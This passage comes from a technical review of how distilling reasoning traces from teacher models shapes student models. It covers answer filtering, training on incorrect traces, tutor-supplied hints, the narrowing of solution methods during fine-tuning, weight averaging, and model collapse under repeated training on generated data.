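The sampling also took a lot of computation. The team drew about 150 million attempts, which would take one A100 graphics processor 160 days. Most of that computation went to the last few percent of problems. With Prop2Diff, 90 percent of the problems would have reached their targets after a little over 15 million attempts.

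Neither rule controls which methods the traces use. If a teacher solves a hard problem by only one method, all 192 traces will use it. Extra attempts make it more likely that a rare method appears at least once, but its expected share of the correct traces stays the same.

### Training on wrong answers

A developer can also keep hard problems by keeping incorrect solutions. Ahmad and colleagues studied this with 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for one collection of programming problems, of which 151,251 passed the tests. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the correct solutions, another on an equal number that failed every test, and a third on all the solutions.

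| Training data | Solutions | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
| Incorrect only | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |

Training on the incorrect solutions gave better results on LiveCodeBench than training on the correct ones, and nearly the same results on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues found that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems. This suggests that losing hard problems can hurt a model more than training on errors does. It does not show that a wrong solution is better training data than a correct solution to the same problem.

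The same imbalance affects other comparisons of correct and incorrect traces. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write 16 traces for each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. If the model solves a problem only 2 percent of the time, almost all of its traces for that problem are incorrect, so the incorrect set over-represents hard problems.

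Students trained only on the incorrect traces reached, on average, 97.7 percent of the accuracy of those trained only on the correct ones. When Yu and colleagues retested a Qwen3 student on the training problems themselves, its accuracy had risen by 21.5 percentage points after incorrect traces and 23.3 after correct ones, so the students had not simply memorised wrong answers. They suggest that students mostly learn habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and sustaining a long derivation, which a trace can demonstrate even if it contains a small mistake.

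Adding incorrect traces helped less as the number of correct traces grew. A student model trained on only 512 correct traces averaged 20.4 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, and adding five times as many incorrect traces raised this to 26.4 percent. Some of that gain may come from having more data, since the second training set was six times as large.

Yu and colleagues also held the total number of attempts roughly constant and found that 500 problems with 128 attempts each trained students about as well as 16,000 problems with four attempts each. This doesn't show that losing problems is harmless, because the two collections differ in both the number of problems and the share of hard ones they keep. A problem with a 2 percent success rate disappears 92 percent of the time after four attempts but only 8 percent of the time after 128, so the smaller collection keeps most of its hard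 problems while the larger one loses most of them. The benchmarks also report average accuracy, which could easily hide a loss on rare kinds of problem.

The largest reported benefit from wrong traces comes from Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*. They trained student models on either correct or incorrect mathematics traces, using the same number of each. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 53.5 percent on mathematics with either set. On general reasoning tests, it scored 51.4 percent after training on correct traces and 66.2 percent after training on incorrect ones.

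The filter may have discarded many good traces. Tian and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the errors in 3,660 of the "incorrect" traces, and it put 71 percent in a category named "Evaluation System". The name suggests that the grading was at fault rather than the reasoning. The category covered only 23 percent of the incorrect traces from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The same student scored 2.8 points lower on general reasoning when trained on the incorrect MMLU traces than when trained on the correct ones, but 3.6 points higher on mathematics.

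Tian and colleagues then trained on both kinds of trace, giving more weight to the ones the student was learning slowly. If Δ is the fall in a trace's loss since the previous pass through the data, then

weight = α[1 − 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))]

where α and β are constants that the developer chooses. The smaller the fall, the larger the weight. For the 7-billion-parameter student, this raised accuracy from 52.7 to 55.2 percent on mathematics and from 65.6 to 67.3 percent on general reasoning, compared with equal weights. A student might also learn a rare method slowly, so this weighting could help to preserve it. But a nonsensical trace would be slow to learn too, and the formula cannot tell them apart.

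*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the most striking comparison, but also the least reliable. To shorten a model's reasoning, the researchers took its traces for 1,000 difficult problems and cut many of them to the part that a simpler model needed to reach the answer. Only 421 of the traces were correct. Training on all 1,000 gave 53.3 percent on HMMT25, a set of competition problems, against 33.3 percent for the correct traces alone. On AIME25 the scores were 50.0 and 43.3 percent. The researchers report that keeping only correct traces had mainly removed long, exploratory ones on difficult problems, as the formula for disappearing problems would predict.

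Still, the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, and each test has only 30 problems, so the 20-point gap on HMMT25 is a difference of six problems. Fan and colleagues' full method scored only 32.7 percent on HMMT25 in their main results, which average 16 attempts per problem and appear to use the same model. That is about as low as the score for the filtered set, so most of the gap may be noise. The model scored 73.3 percent on AIME25 before any of this training, so training on either set made it worse on that test.

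### What the filter protects against

Training on wrong traces can seriously harm a student model if they are wrong enough. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) used Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, as the teacher and a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family as the student. The student solved 23 percent of MATH test problems after training on correct traces, 19 percent after training on incorrect ones and 17 percent after training on MATH's human-written solutions.

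Next, Chandra and colleagues had the teacher write deliberately bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and replaced some of the correct traces with them.

| Share of deliberately bad traces | Student's accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The untrained student had scored 12 percent without any worked examples in its prompt, so training on a full set of bad traces made it worse. The teacher's ordinary mistakes were much milder. Chandra and colleagues read ten of its incorrect traces and found only minor problems in six. This helps explain why a student can learn from ordinary wrong traces. It also suggests that the results might not carry over to a teacher working on problems far beyond its ability.

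How much filtering helps also depends on the type of task. It clearly helped in Countdown, where a model must combine given numbers with basic arithmetic to hit a target exactly. The student scored 36 percent after training on correct traces and 16 percent after training on incorrect ones, and two other students showed similar gaps. In medicine, a trace can contain a dangerous error that nobody notices, so results from school mathematics are a poor guide to how many errors are tolerable there.

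Answer filtering does not remove all errors either. Chandra and colleagues read ten of Gemma's traces with correct answers and found fundamentally flawed reasoning in four. One problem was to count the four-course programmes a student can choose from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, if the programme must include English and at least one mathematics course. The model counted the three programmes with both mathematics courses, then counted the same three again under two other descriptions, and got 9. This total is correct only because three other programmes include Algebra but not Geometry, and three more include Geometry but not Algebra.

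Lucky answers like this are more common among the kept traces for hard problems. Suppose a flawed trace reaches the right answer 1 percent of the time. If the teacher reasons correctly in 80 percent of its attempts, only about one kept trace in 400 is flawed. If it reasons correctly in 1 percent of attempts, about half of the kept traces are flawed. Difficulty-aware sampling collects the most traces for these hard problems, so it needs to check the reasoning as well as the answer, but Tong and colleagues checked only the answer.

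The value of a filter therefore depends on what it removes. Filtering helped on Countdown, hurt on LiveCodeBench, and made little difference in most of Yu and colleagues' tests. Guha and colleagues left it out of their final recipe for OpenThoughts. A sensible compromise might be to use correct traces wherever they exist and incorrect ones only for problems that would otherwise disappear from the data, but none of these experiments tested that.

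### Giving the teacher hints

If a teacher keeps failing on a problem, someone can help it to finish. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, did this for 2,500 problems from the AIME and from mathematical olympiads, most of which ask for proofs. The teacher was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as a tutor and had a human-written reference solution to each problem. The procedure works as follows:

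1. The tutor breaks the reference solution into steps.
2. The teacher writes a solution, and the tutor checks it several times. The trace enters the dataset only if every check accepts it.
3. If the tutor rejects the solution, it finds the last paragraph of the reasoning that made progress, and a program deletes everything after that.
4. The tutor writes a hint about the first missing step, in the teacher's own style, and the teacher continues from there.

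The first hints only state the next goal. If the teacher completes no new step, the hints become stronger, and at the highest level the tutor carries out the difficult step itself. The hints weaken again once the teacher makes progress. In early runs the teacher often did not follow the hints, so for 200 tokens after a hint the software blocked words such as "Wait" and "But" and stopped the teacher from ending its reasoning.

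The teacher solved 768 problems without help and completed another 1,362 with hints, for a total of 2,130. Mahdavi and colleagues dropped 121 traces with technical defects and trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the other 2,009. They compared it with students trained on the teacher's unaided traces. The last two columns come from 1,440 attempts at olympiad proofs, which model judges scored from 0 to 7.

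| Training data | Traces | AIME accuracy | Mean proof score | Proofs scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unaided traces | 2,500 | 60.6% | 0.97 | 20 |
| Correct unaided traces | 768 | 59.9% | 1.04 | 29 |
| Traces with hints added where needed | 2,009 | 64.4% | 1.15 | 41 |

The first two rows also test filtering. Discarding more than two thirds of the problems barely changed the AIME score and slightly raised the proof score, so the large loss that Fan and colleagues found from filtering did not recur here.

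The hinted traces did better than both. On the AIME, they led the full unaided set by 3.9 points (95 percent interval 1.0 to 6.9) and the correct traces alone by 4.6 points. Their gain in mean proof score over the correct traces was too uncertain to rule out zero. The hinted set was also much larger than the correct-only set, which came from one attempt per problem and would have recovered some of the missing problems with more attempts. The experiment therefore does not settle whether hints are better than Tong and colleagues' extra sampling. Extra sampling might not have helped much either with the 370 problems that the teacher could not finish even with the strongest hints.

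Hints could add some methods and remove others. They can lead a teacher to a human method that it would never have sampled, which filtering and resampling cannot do. But the tutor measures progress by the steps of a single reference solution, so it may treat a valid alternative as a failure and steer the teacher back to the reference. The references came from Art of Problem Solving, where people often post several methods for the same problem, so running the procedure once for each posted method could keep more of them.

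## How a student can become narrower than its training data

A student can use fewer methods than the traces it learned from. This is puzzling at first, because the usual loss penalises a student for dropping anything its data contains. Suppose a dataset halves a product in 90 percent of its handshake traces and adds person by person in the other 10 percent. If the student chooses halving with probability p, its average loss on that choice is

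loss = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where it is 0.33. It rises to 0.47 at p = 0.99 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. A student that fitted the data perfectly would therefore keep both methods in the same proportions as the data.

But a student's choice of method depends on the particular problem rather than being made once for all of them, and many problems in the dataset have only one trace.

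### What one trace per problem teaches

A developer with 100 traces, 50 that use halving and 50 that use adding, could spread them over 100 problems with one trace each, or over 50 problems with one trace of each method. Both datasets have the same overall mixture of methods.

If every problem has both methods, the student sees the same problem followed by two different openings. It cannot predict which one comes next, so its best prediction gives each a probability of one half. If every problem has only one trace, the student can memorise which method goes with which problem, and its loss on the choice can fall to zero. It can only do this after the first epoch, or full pass through the data, because until then every problem is new and splitting the probability between the two methods is still best.

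A student model can't rely on memory to solve a new problem, but by then it has learned to choose a method with confidence. It may pick a method because of a detail of wording that happened to go with that method in training. For example, suppose half of the new problems can be solved only by halving and the other half only by adding. The student might give one method 95 percent of the probability because of a detail that has nothing to do with which method works.

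| Arrangement of the 100 traces | Student's choice on a new problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method per problem | 95% on one method | 50% | 67% |
| Both methods per problem | 50% on each | 50% | 99.6% |

The confident student has overfitted in the ordinary way. On new traces that use each method half the time, its average loss on the choice of method would be 1.52, compared with 0.69 for the balanced student. A developer could therefore detect the overfitting by measuring loss on held-out problems, at least in a case this simple.

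There is often a good reason to prefer one method, and a student that learned the reason could choose well on new problems. But a trace that opens with "Multiply 10 by 9" does not contain that reason.

### Choices without stated reasons

Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, built a task to isolate such choices. Each problem defines a set of variables in terms of one another, and the solver must find the value of one of them. For example, the solver might have to find e given a = 3, b = a + 4, c = b + 2, d = a + 5 and e = d + 1. Two chains start from a, and only the one through d leads to e.

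A forward solution starts at a and calculates d, then e. The first step requires choosing between b and d, but the solution gives no reason for choosing d. A reverse solution starts from the target and substitutes backwards to get e = d + 1 = a + 6 = 9. Each step follows from the one before, so the solution doesn't require a choice.

In the real task, each of the two chains had ten steps. Nguyen and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and EvoLM-1B, on 6,400 such problems for 16 epochs and tested them on 1,000 more. With reverse solutions, both models soon reached nearly perfect pass@k at every k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept rising, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell, with larger drops at larger k.

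The models had become overconfident in their first step. The probability they gave to their chosen branch rose steeply during training, and by the end it was high whether the branch was right or wrong. Shuffling the order of the equations, which doesn't change the answer, could make a model switch branches. When a model gave high probability to a wrong branch, drawing more samples mostly repeated the mistake.

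Forward and reverse solutions differ in more than the choice, so as a control, Nguyen and colleagues kept the forward solutions but put a reason for the first step in front of each. In the small problem above, the reason would be that e depends on d, so the solution should begin with d. With these reasons added, pass@32 stayed at practically 100 percent through all 16 epochs for Qwen and rose from 94 to 100 percent for EvoLM. Pass@1 reached 93 percent for Qwen and 80 percent for EvoLM.

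This is good evidence that the unexplained choice caused the fall. Other explanations may not help, though, because this one lists the whole chain from the target back to the first branch, so the student in effect does the reverse search before it starts calculating. A trace with the explanation "I will use symmetry because it is simplest" would give a student much less to learn from.

The same fall appeared when reinforcement learning followed one epoch of fine-tuning, again only with forward solutions. But only one branch in this task is ever correct, so no valid method can disappear. The experiment explains how unwarranted confidence lowers pass@k, but a different test is needed to find out whether the same thing happens to alternative valid solutions.

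### Variety across problems and within them

For that test, Nguyen and colleagues used two public collections of solutions to GSM8K's grade-school problems, one in prose and the other in Python. They built two training sets, each half prose and half code. Every problem had a solution in only one form in the first set and in both forms in the second.

The first arrangement produced the familiar pattern, with pass@1 rising throughout and pass@k at large k rising and then dropping sharply. Under the second, pass@k at large k dropped only slightly. The team also drew 64 solutions to each test question and counted how many used code. Students from the first arrangement increasingly answered a given question either almost always in code or almost always in prose, while students from the second kept a more even mix on each question. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved the same way as the smaller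 models.

In one sense, the students in the first arrangement copied their data faithfully, because each training problem had one form and they learned to give each problem one form. But they lost the variety in the data, which had existed only between problems. Knowing that a dataset is half one method and half another is therefore not enough to predict what a student will do. The developer also needs to know how many methods the dataset includes for each problem, and Ju and colleagues found only one for most of the OpenThoughts3 problems they examined.

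Prose and code also differ in form rather than method, since a Python program can halve a product just as a paragraph can. Board games offer something closer to a choice between real alternatives, because a position can have several equally good moves. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on small games of this kind. Standard fine-tuning reduced the variety of their moves more than was necessary for the gain in accuracy. Training on several of the best moves for each position prevented part of the loss.

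With a fixed number of traces, including two methods for every problem instead of one halves the number of problems covered, and the dropped problems may include rare ones.

### Narrowing from one epoch to the next

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, followed this narrowing through ten epochs of training. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on 30,000 examples from a set of reworded mathematics problems, then drew 100 traces for each test problem in GSM8K. They measured three things:

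- the number of different final answers, divided by the number of traces
- the number of different sequences of arithmetic operations, divided by the number of traces
- how far apart the traces were in embedding distance.

All three measures fell steadily during training. The first had to fall somewhat, because a GSM8K problem has one right answer and a more accurate student gives fewer wrong ones. The second is closer to a count of methods, but it treats the same calculations in a different order as a new sequence. None of the three can distinguish a drop in mistakes from a drop in variety among correct solutions.

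Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the narrowing due to greater accuracy from the rest. They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released copies from every stage of training. Fine-tuning one 7-billion-parameter version on about 2.3 million traces from two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, cut the embedding distance between its outputs by 62 percent, averaged over 15 tasks. When they compared only correct outputs, 57 to 64 percent of the drop remained in mathematics, but less than 10 percent remained in one programming test. So part of the narrowing is greater accuracy, and how much depends on the task. They removed the reasoning before comparing responses, so two responses that looked alike may have come from different methods.

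Dang and colleagues also worked out how narrowing affects pass@k. If ρ is the student's success rate on a problem, then over a set of problems

average pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − average ρ)² + variance of ρ]^(k/2)

For k = 2 the two sides are equal. A student that solves each of two problems half the time has an average success rate of 0.5 with zero variance, which gives a pass@2 of 75 percent. A student that always solves one and never the other has the same average but a variance of 0.25, and its pass@2 is 50 percent. During fine-tuning the average success rate rose, but success rates on individual problems also moved towards 0 and 1. At large k, the added variance outweighed the higher average.

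### Averaging early and late weights

Stopping early would preserve more variety but give up accuracy. Dang and colleagues instead saved a copy of the student after the first epoch and averaged its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with those of the later student:

averaged weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

The averaged student is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than the final student. Its pass@1 and pass@k both kept improving as the late copy trained for longer. On a 500-problem subset of MATH, the averaged Gemma model did 5 to 7 percent better than the final one when a grading model or a vote chose among several samples. Raising the temperature of the final student also gave more varied samples, but they were less accurate, and its pass@k stayed below the averaged student's.

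The averaged student also reached a higher pass@1 with less data in later reinforcement learning. Dang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why the starting point matters. In a simple model with several equally good choices and one bad one, they proved that training with common reinforcement learning rules converges on a single good choice. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps the good choices in their original proportions, so it does not restore a choice that fine-tuning has made rare.

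The narrowing was milder on long traces. Dang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, which pairs mathematics, science and programming questions with traces from DeepSeek-R1. On AIME problems, pass@k never fell, but its growth slowed at k = 16 and 32 while pass@1 kept climbing. Averaging the student with its copy from the third epoch improved both. This setting is much closer to how developers train reasoning models, so the steep falls in the GSM8K experiments probably overstate the problem for those models. Long traces often try out an approach before committing to it, so they may include some of the missing reasons for choosing it.

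### A loss that limits confidence

Other researchers have changed the loss itself. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, started from the observation that ordinary training keeps pushing up the probability of a solution long after the student could find it in a few samples. If a developer plans to draw N samples, the student only needs to produce the solution once among them. For a student that gives the training solution a probability p, they therefore used

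loss = −log[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that the solution appears at least once in N samples. When N = 1, it equals p, and the formula becomes the ordinary loss, −log p.

For larger N, each training step is the ordinary step multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]

With N = 64, F is 0.97 when p is 0.001, so training proceeds almost as usual. F falls to 0.72 when p is 0.01, and to less than 0.01 when p is 0.1. Once the student is likely to produce a solution at least once in 64 samples, training nearly stops raising that solution's probability, which leaves more probability for other solutions.

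The need for this was greatest when the model learned to give answers without working. When Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MATH this way for four epochs with the ordinary loss, pass@1 rose from 4.4 to 7.4 percent, but pass@256 fell from 65.2 to 44.5 percent. They also found that training on the easiest problems late in the first epoch lowered pass@256. Answer filtering keeps the most traces for easy problems, so it could add to this effect.

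Next they trained the model on MATH's worked solutions. The probability of an answer is now a sum over every line of reasoning that leads to it, so they estimated this probability by sampling. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Epoch | Pass@1, ordinary loss | Pass@1, new loss | Pass@64, ordinary loss | Pass@64, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 8.3 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
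| 5 | 9.9 | 7.8 | 60.9 | 64.3 |

The new loss had raised pass@64 by 3.4 points by the fifth epoch but lowered pass@1 by 2.1 points. Even with the ordinary loss, pass@64 hardly fell. No model wrote these worked solutions, so a teacher model cannot have caused any overconfidence here. A human-written textbook with one solution per problem carries the same risk, and a developer with a teacher model can easily ask for more solutions.

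The formula limits confidence in an answer but has no term for methods. A student could satisfy it by spreading probability over several wordings of one method, or over wrong answers. *SED-SFT* (2026) instead encourages variety only at tokens where the reasoning could branch, since variety elsewhere may only reduce accuracy. This comes closer to addressing the problem Nguyen and colleagues describe, although the branches may still be different wordings of the same method.

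### New solutions from a stronger teacher

Even so, distillation often seems to give a student more ways to solve a problem than it had before. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, compared base models with students trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They drew 256 solutions per problem, grouped similar ones by the strings of characters they shared, and counted the groups among correct solutions. The table shows the average count per problem before and after fine-tuning.

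| Student size | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 4.4 → 22.2 | 4.4 → 14.4 | 15.1 → 26.4 |
| 7 billion | 7.3 → 39.1 | 3.6 → 16.3 | 19.9 → 23.8 |
| 14 billion | 7.5 → 38.5 | 6.7 → 21.2 | 32.8 → 24.1 |

Eight of the nine counts rose, whereas reinforcement learning on the same base models lowered all nine. The DeepSeek students had learned from several traces per problem, so Matsutani and colleagues also trained the smallest model on a set with one trace per problem. Its counts rose too, from 4.4 to 6.9 on AIME 2024 and from 15.1 to 27.6 on AMC 2023.

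These groups are based on character overlap, not on method. Character overlap is an even cruder measure than the text scores that failed Lee and colleagues' tests, and the result depends heavily on the threshold used to separate groups. For the 7-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024, the count rose from 7.3 to 39.1 under one threshold but only from 3.3 to 5.6 under a looser one. A more accurate student also has more correct solutions to sort, which produces more groups even if its mixture of methods stays the same. The count fell only for the largest model on AMC 2023, where the base model already had more groups of correct solutions than any other in the table.

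Still, there is better evidence than the group counts that students gain something. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that a student that learned only a teacher's style of reasoning became more accurate but did not solve a wider range of problems. The range widened when the student also gained new knowledge.

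The two sets of findings are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Matsutani and colleagues compared students with base models that could barely solve the hardest problems, so almost any correct solution was new. Dang and colleagues compared a student with earlier copies of itself, mostly on easy problems that it soon learned to solve. A student can gain methods from its teacher in the first epoch and then concentrate on a few of them in the next four. It could finish with more methods than it started with but fewer than its training traces contain.

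### Suppressed methods and lost methods

A student may still be able to use a method that never appears in its samples. The method is suppressed if the student can carry it out when steered toward it, and lost if the student cannot carry it out even then.

Sampling settings alone can suppress a method. The earlier student that fits its data perfectly chooses halving 90 percent of the time. If its first token settles the choice, sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens, raises the probability of halving to 97.5 percent. Many developers also use a setting called top-p to keep only the most likely tokens that together reach 95 percent. Halving reaches 95 percent by itself, so the student never adds, even though it has learned the correct proportions. DeepSeek recommends both settings for its distilled models.

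The first token of a trace can greatly affect the rest. Nguyen and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled students, which had learned from a mixture of direct solutions and longer ones that check and revise their steps. Starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" usually led to a longer solution of this kind, while starting with "To" usually led to a direct one. Accuracy varied by up to 20 percent between openings, and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

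The students often chose the wrong kind of response. When asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, an 8-billion-parameter student answered 116 by default. When its response began with "Okay", it checked its work and gave the correct answer, 146. Asked for the capital of Greece, a smaller student correctly answered Athens when its response began with "The", but reasoned its way to Thessaloniki when it began with "Okay".

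Nguyen and colleagues then used this to recover coverage. They fine-tuned two small models on mathematics problems until pass@k at large k had fallen, then picked the first token of each sample at random from the eight most likely tokens and sampled the rest as usual. This raised pass@k well above its level under default sampling. They also compared this method with raising the temperature to 1.3, and the table gives the results on GSM8K in percent.

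| Student | Epochs | Pass@1, first token varied | Pass@1, higher temperature | Pass@64, first token varied | Pass@64, higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 38 | 31 | 93 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8 | 42 | 41 | 91 | 90 |
| EvoLM-1B | 2 | 12 | 8 | 78 | 71 |
| EvoLM-1B | 8 | 17 | 15 | 79 | 80 |

Varying the first token was clearly better after two epochs, but the advantage had nearly disappeared after eight, when the loss of coverage was at its worst. The first token may therefore be less special than Nguyen and colleagues suggest. Their main conclusion, that much of the missing coverage was suppressed, still holds because both techniques reached correct answers that ordinary sampling had stopped finding, without changing the student's weights.

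Dang and colleagues have further evidence of suppression. At the end of fine-tuning, four ordinary samples from a small Qwen model included the right answer for 65 percent of problems, while the model's four most probable distinct answers included it for 81 percent. The samples were repeating the most probable answer and missing right answers ranked slightly lower. Weight averaging can't show whether a method was suppressed or lost, because it brings back variety from a saved copy and could restore a method that the final student had lost completely.

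Karouzos and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. When they made their Olmo students answer without reasoning first, accuracy on hard tasks dropped and the variety of the answers did not recover. They conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that a developer cannot undo it at the sampling stage alone. But this does not establish that methods were lost, because the weights could still give a suppressed method a low probability, and switching off reasoning is only one way to look for it. Loss is still possible, and *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes part of the decline in variety to fine-tuning degrading what a model learned in pre-training.

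The experiments show suppression of correct answers but do not establish what happens to solution methods. GSM8K is poorly suited to studying this because so few of its problems have several workable methods. An extra correct answer could easily come from applying the usual method without a mistake. A direct test would ask the student to use a named method and compare its success before and after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues had a model follow plans in a similar way, but they did not repeat the test after fine-tuning on a teacher's traces.

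A suppressed method may affect the next dataset in the same way as a lost one. If the developer uses the student as a teacher and samples it with the usual settings, its traces will leave out the method, and the next student will have no examples to learn it from.

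## What repeated training on model output does to rare cases

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration of what can happen when omissions pass from one model to the next, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from them. They then fine-tuned the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on revival architecture. Nine rounds later, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

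They called this process model collapse and divided it into two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the real distribution, which contain the rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. Anyone reading the output would notice late collapse, as with the jackrabbits, but early collapse is harder to see because a dataset could lose all its handshake problems with couples and still look fine.

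Nobody checked whether the continuations were true, whereas developers often check the answers in reasoning traces. The theory below leaves checking out as well.

### Losing rare cases by chance

The simplest theory assumes a model that exactly copies the proportions in its training data. In each round, a developer draws N samples from the current model and trains the next one on those samples alone. A rare case with share p is absent from the samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With 1,000 samples, a case that makes up one in a thousand examples has a 37 percent chance of being absent. A hard problem can disappear in answer filtering in the same way.

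The expected number of examples of the case in the next dataset is Np, so its expected share is still p. But once the number is zero it stays zero, because an exact copier can't produce a case that is missing from its training data. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that this process is the same as Wright–Fisher drift, the standard account in population genetics of how harmless gene variants die out by chance in a finite population.

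Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, uses the same theory to track overall diversity. Let H be the chance that two items drawn at random from a model differ:

H = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Now draw two items from the next model. With probability 1/N, both go back to the same training sample, so they are identical. Otherwise they go back to two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability H. Therefore

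expected H after one round = (1 − 1/N) × H

With 1,000 samples per round, ten rounds reduce expected diversity by only 1 percent, but a case that starts at one in a thousand has about an 84 percent chance of disappearing. Overall diversity is therefore a poor warning sign for the loss of rare cases. The case's average share is also a poor sign, because over many repetitions of the whole process it would stay at 0.1 percent. The few repetitions where the case survives, with an average share of about 0.6 percent, would offset those where it disappears. But a developer runs the process only once, and would probably lose the case.

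According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. In a large dataset, a model that exactly copied the frequencies in its training data would have a 50% chance of losing a case with ten examples after about 27 rounds, and a case with 100 examples after nearly 290. Developers are unlikely to run that many rounds, so chance alone is mainly a risk for cases with a handful of examples. It would hardly affect a method that appears in thousands of traces.

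Larger datasets also slow the loss. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves for simple statistical models that collapse occurs unless the developer keeps the old data or enlarges the dataset quickly enough. The formula for H shows why growth helps. If a dataset starts at 1,000 samples and doubles every round, the factors (1 − 1/1000), (1 − 1/2000) and so on multiply to about 99.8 percent, however many rounds follow. But growth can't bring back a case that was absent from the first 1,000 samples.

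Real models do not copy their training data exactly. Gilestro compared several small neural networks with the theory and found that its predictions erred in both directions. Two networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost variety more slowly than the theory predicts, but they also preserved spurious items. An image generator concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster than predicted.

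In Riis's models, which predict each word from the few words before it, rare sequences of words disappear before the words themselves do, so a count of words would not show this loss. The models then fall back on shorter sequences and write more generic prose. A reasoning model might likewise keep every formula that a rare method needs but stop combining them in the right order, although Riis did not test this.

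### Losing them faster through biased sampling

An exact copier leaves the expected share of a case unchanged only if the developer samples from it without bias. Most developers favour likely outputs, for instance by lowering the temperature. Suppose a developer could draw whole solutions at temperature τ from a model that uses one method with probability p and another with probability 1 − p. If the two methods are equally varied in wording, then

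new share = p^(1/τ) / [p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)]

At a temperature of 0.7, a method with a 10 percent share falls to 4.2 percent after one round, 1.1 percent after two and 0.2 percent after three. A larger dataset does not help, because the expected share is falling. The rate of loss also increases, from 58 percent of the method's share in the first round to 73 percent of the remaining share in the second.

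In practice, language models apply temperature to one token at a time, which can give a different result from applying it to whole solutions. Suppose a model starts half its solutions with halving and half with adding. It words the halving solution only one way but has ten equally likely wordings for the adding solution. Lowering the temperature token by token leaves each opening at 50 percent, because equal probabilities stay equal. Applying a temperature of 0.7 to whole solutions would reduce adding to 27 percent, because each of its wordings has a probability of only 5 percent, while the single halving solution has 50 percent. The fall from 10 to 4.2 percent still applies if the first token determines the method, but otherwise the loss could be larger or smaller.

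Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each step. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues point out in *FORTIFAI* (2025) that such procedures over-represent common cases even if the model matches the real distribution perfectly. The jackrabbit text in Shumailov and colleagues' results may therefore be due as much to the sampling method as to the repeated training.

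Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, worked out what a missing tail does to the next model. They ranked items by frequency, with the item at rank i having a share proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Their simplified learner gets an item right if it has seen it in training and wrong if it has not. If the first model trains on T₀ real examples, it will have seen few items beyond rank

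k ≈ T₀^(1/β)

A developer who discards unlikely outputs moves this cut-off closer to the common items. A second model that trains on T outputs of the first then has a test error of roughly

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

Generating more data shrinks only the first term. If β is 1.5 and the first model was trained on a million real examples, k is about 10,000 and the second term is about 1 percent. Even a billion generated examples would not reduce that 1 percent, since none of them contains the missing items. With more rounds of the same size, the second term grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

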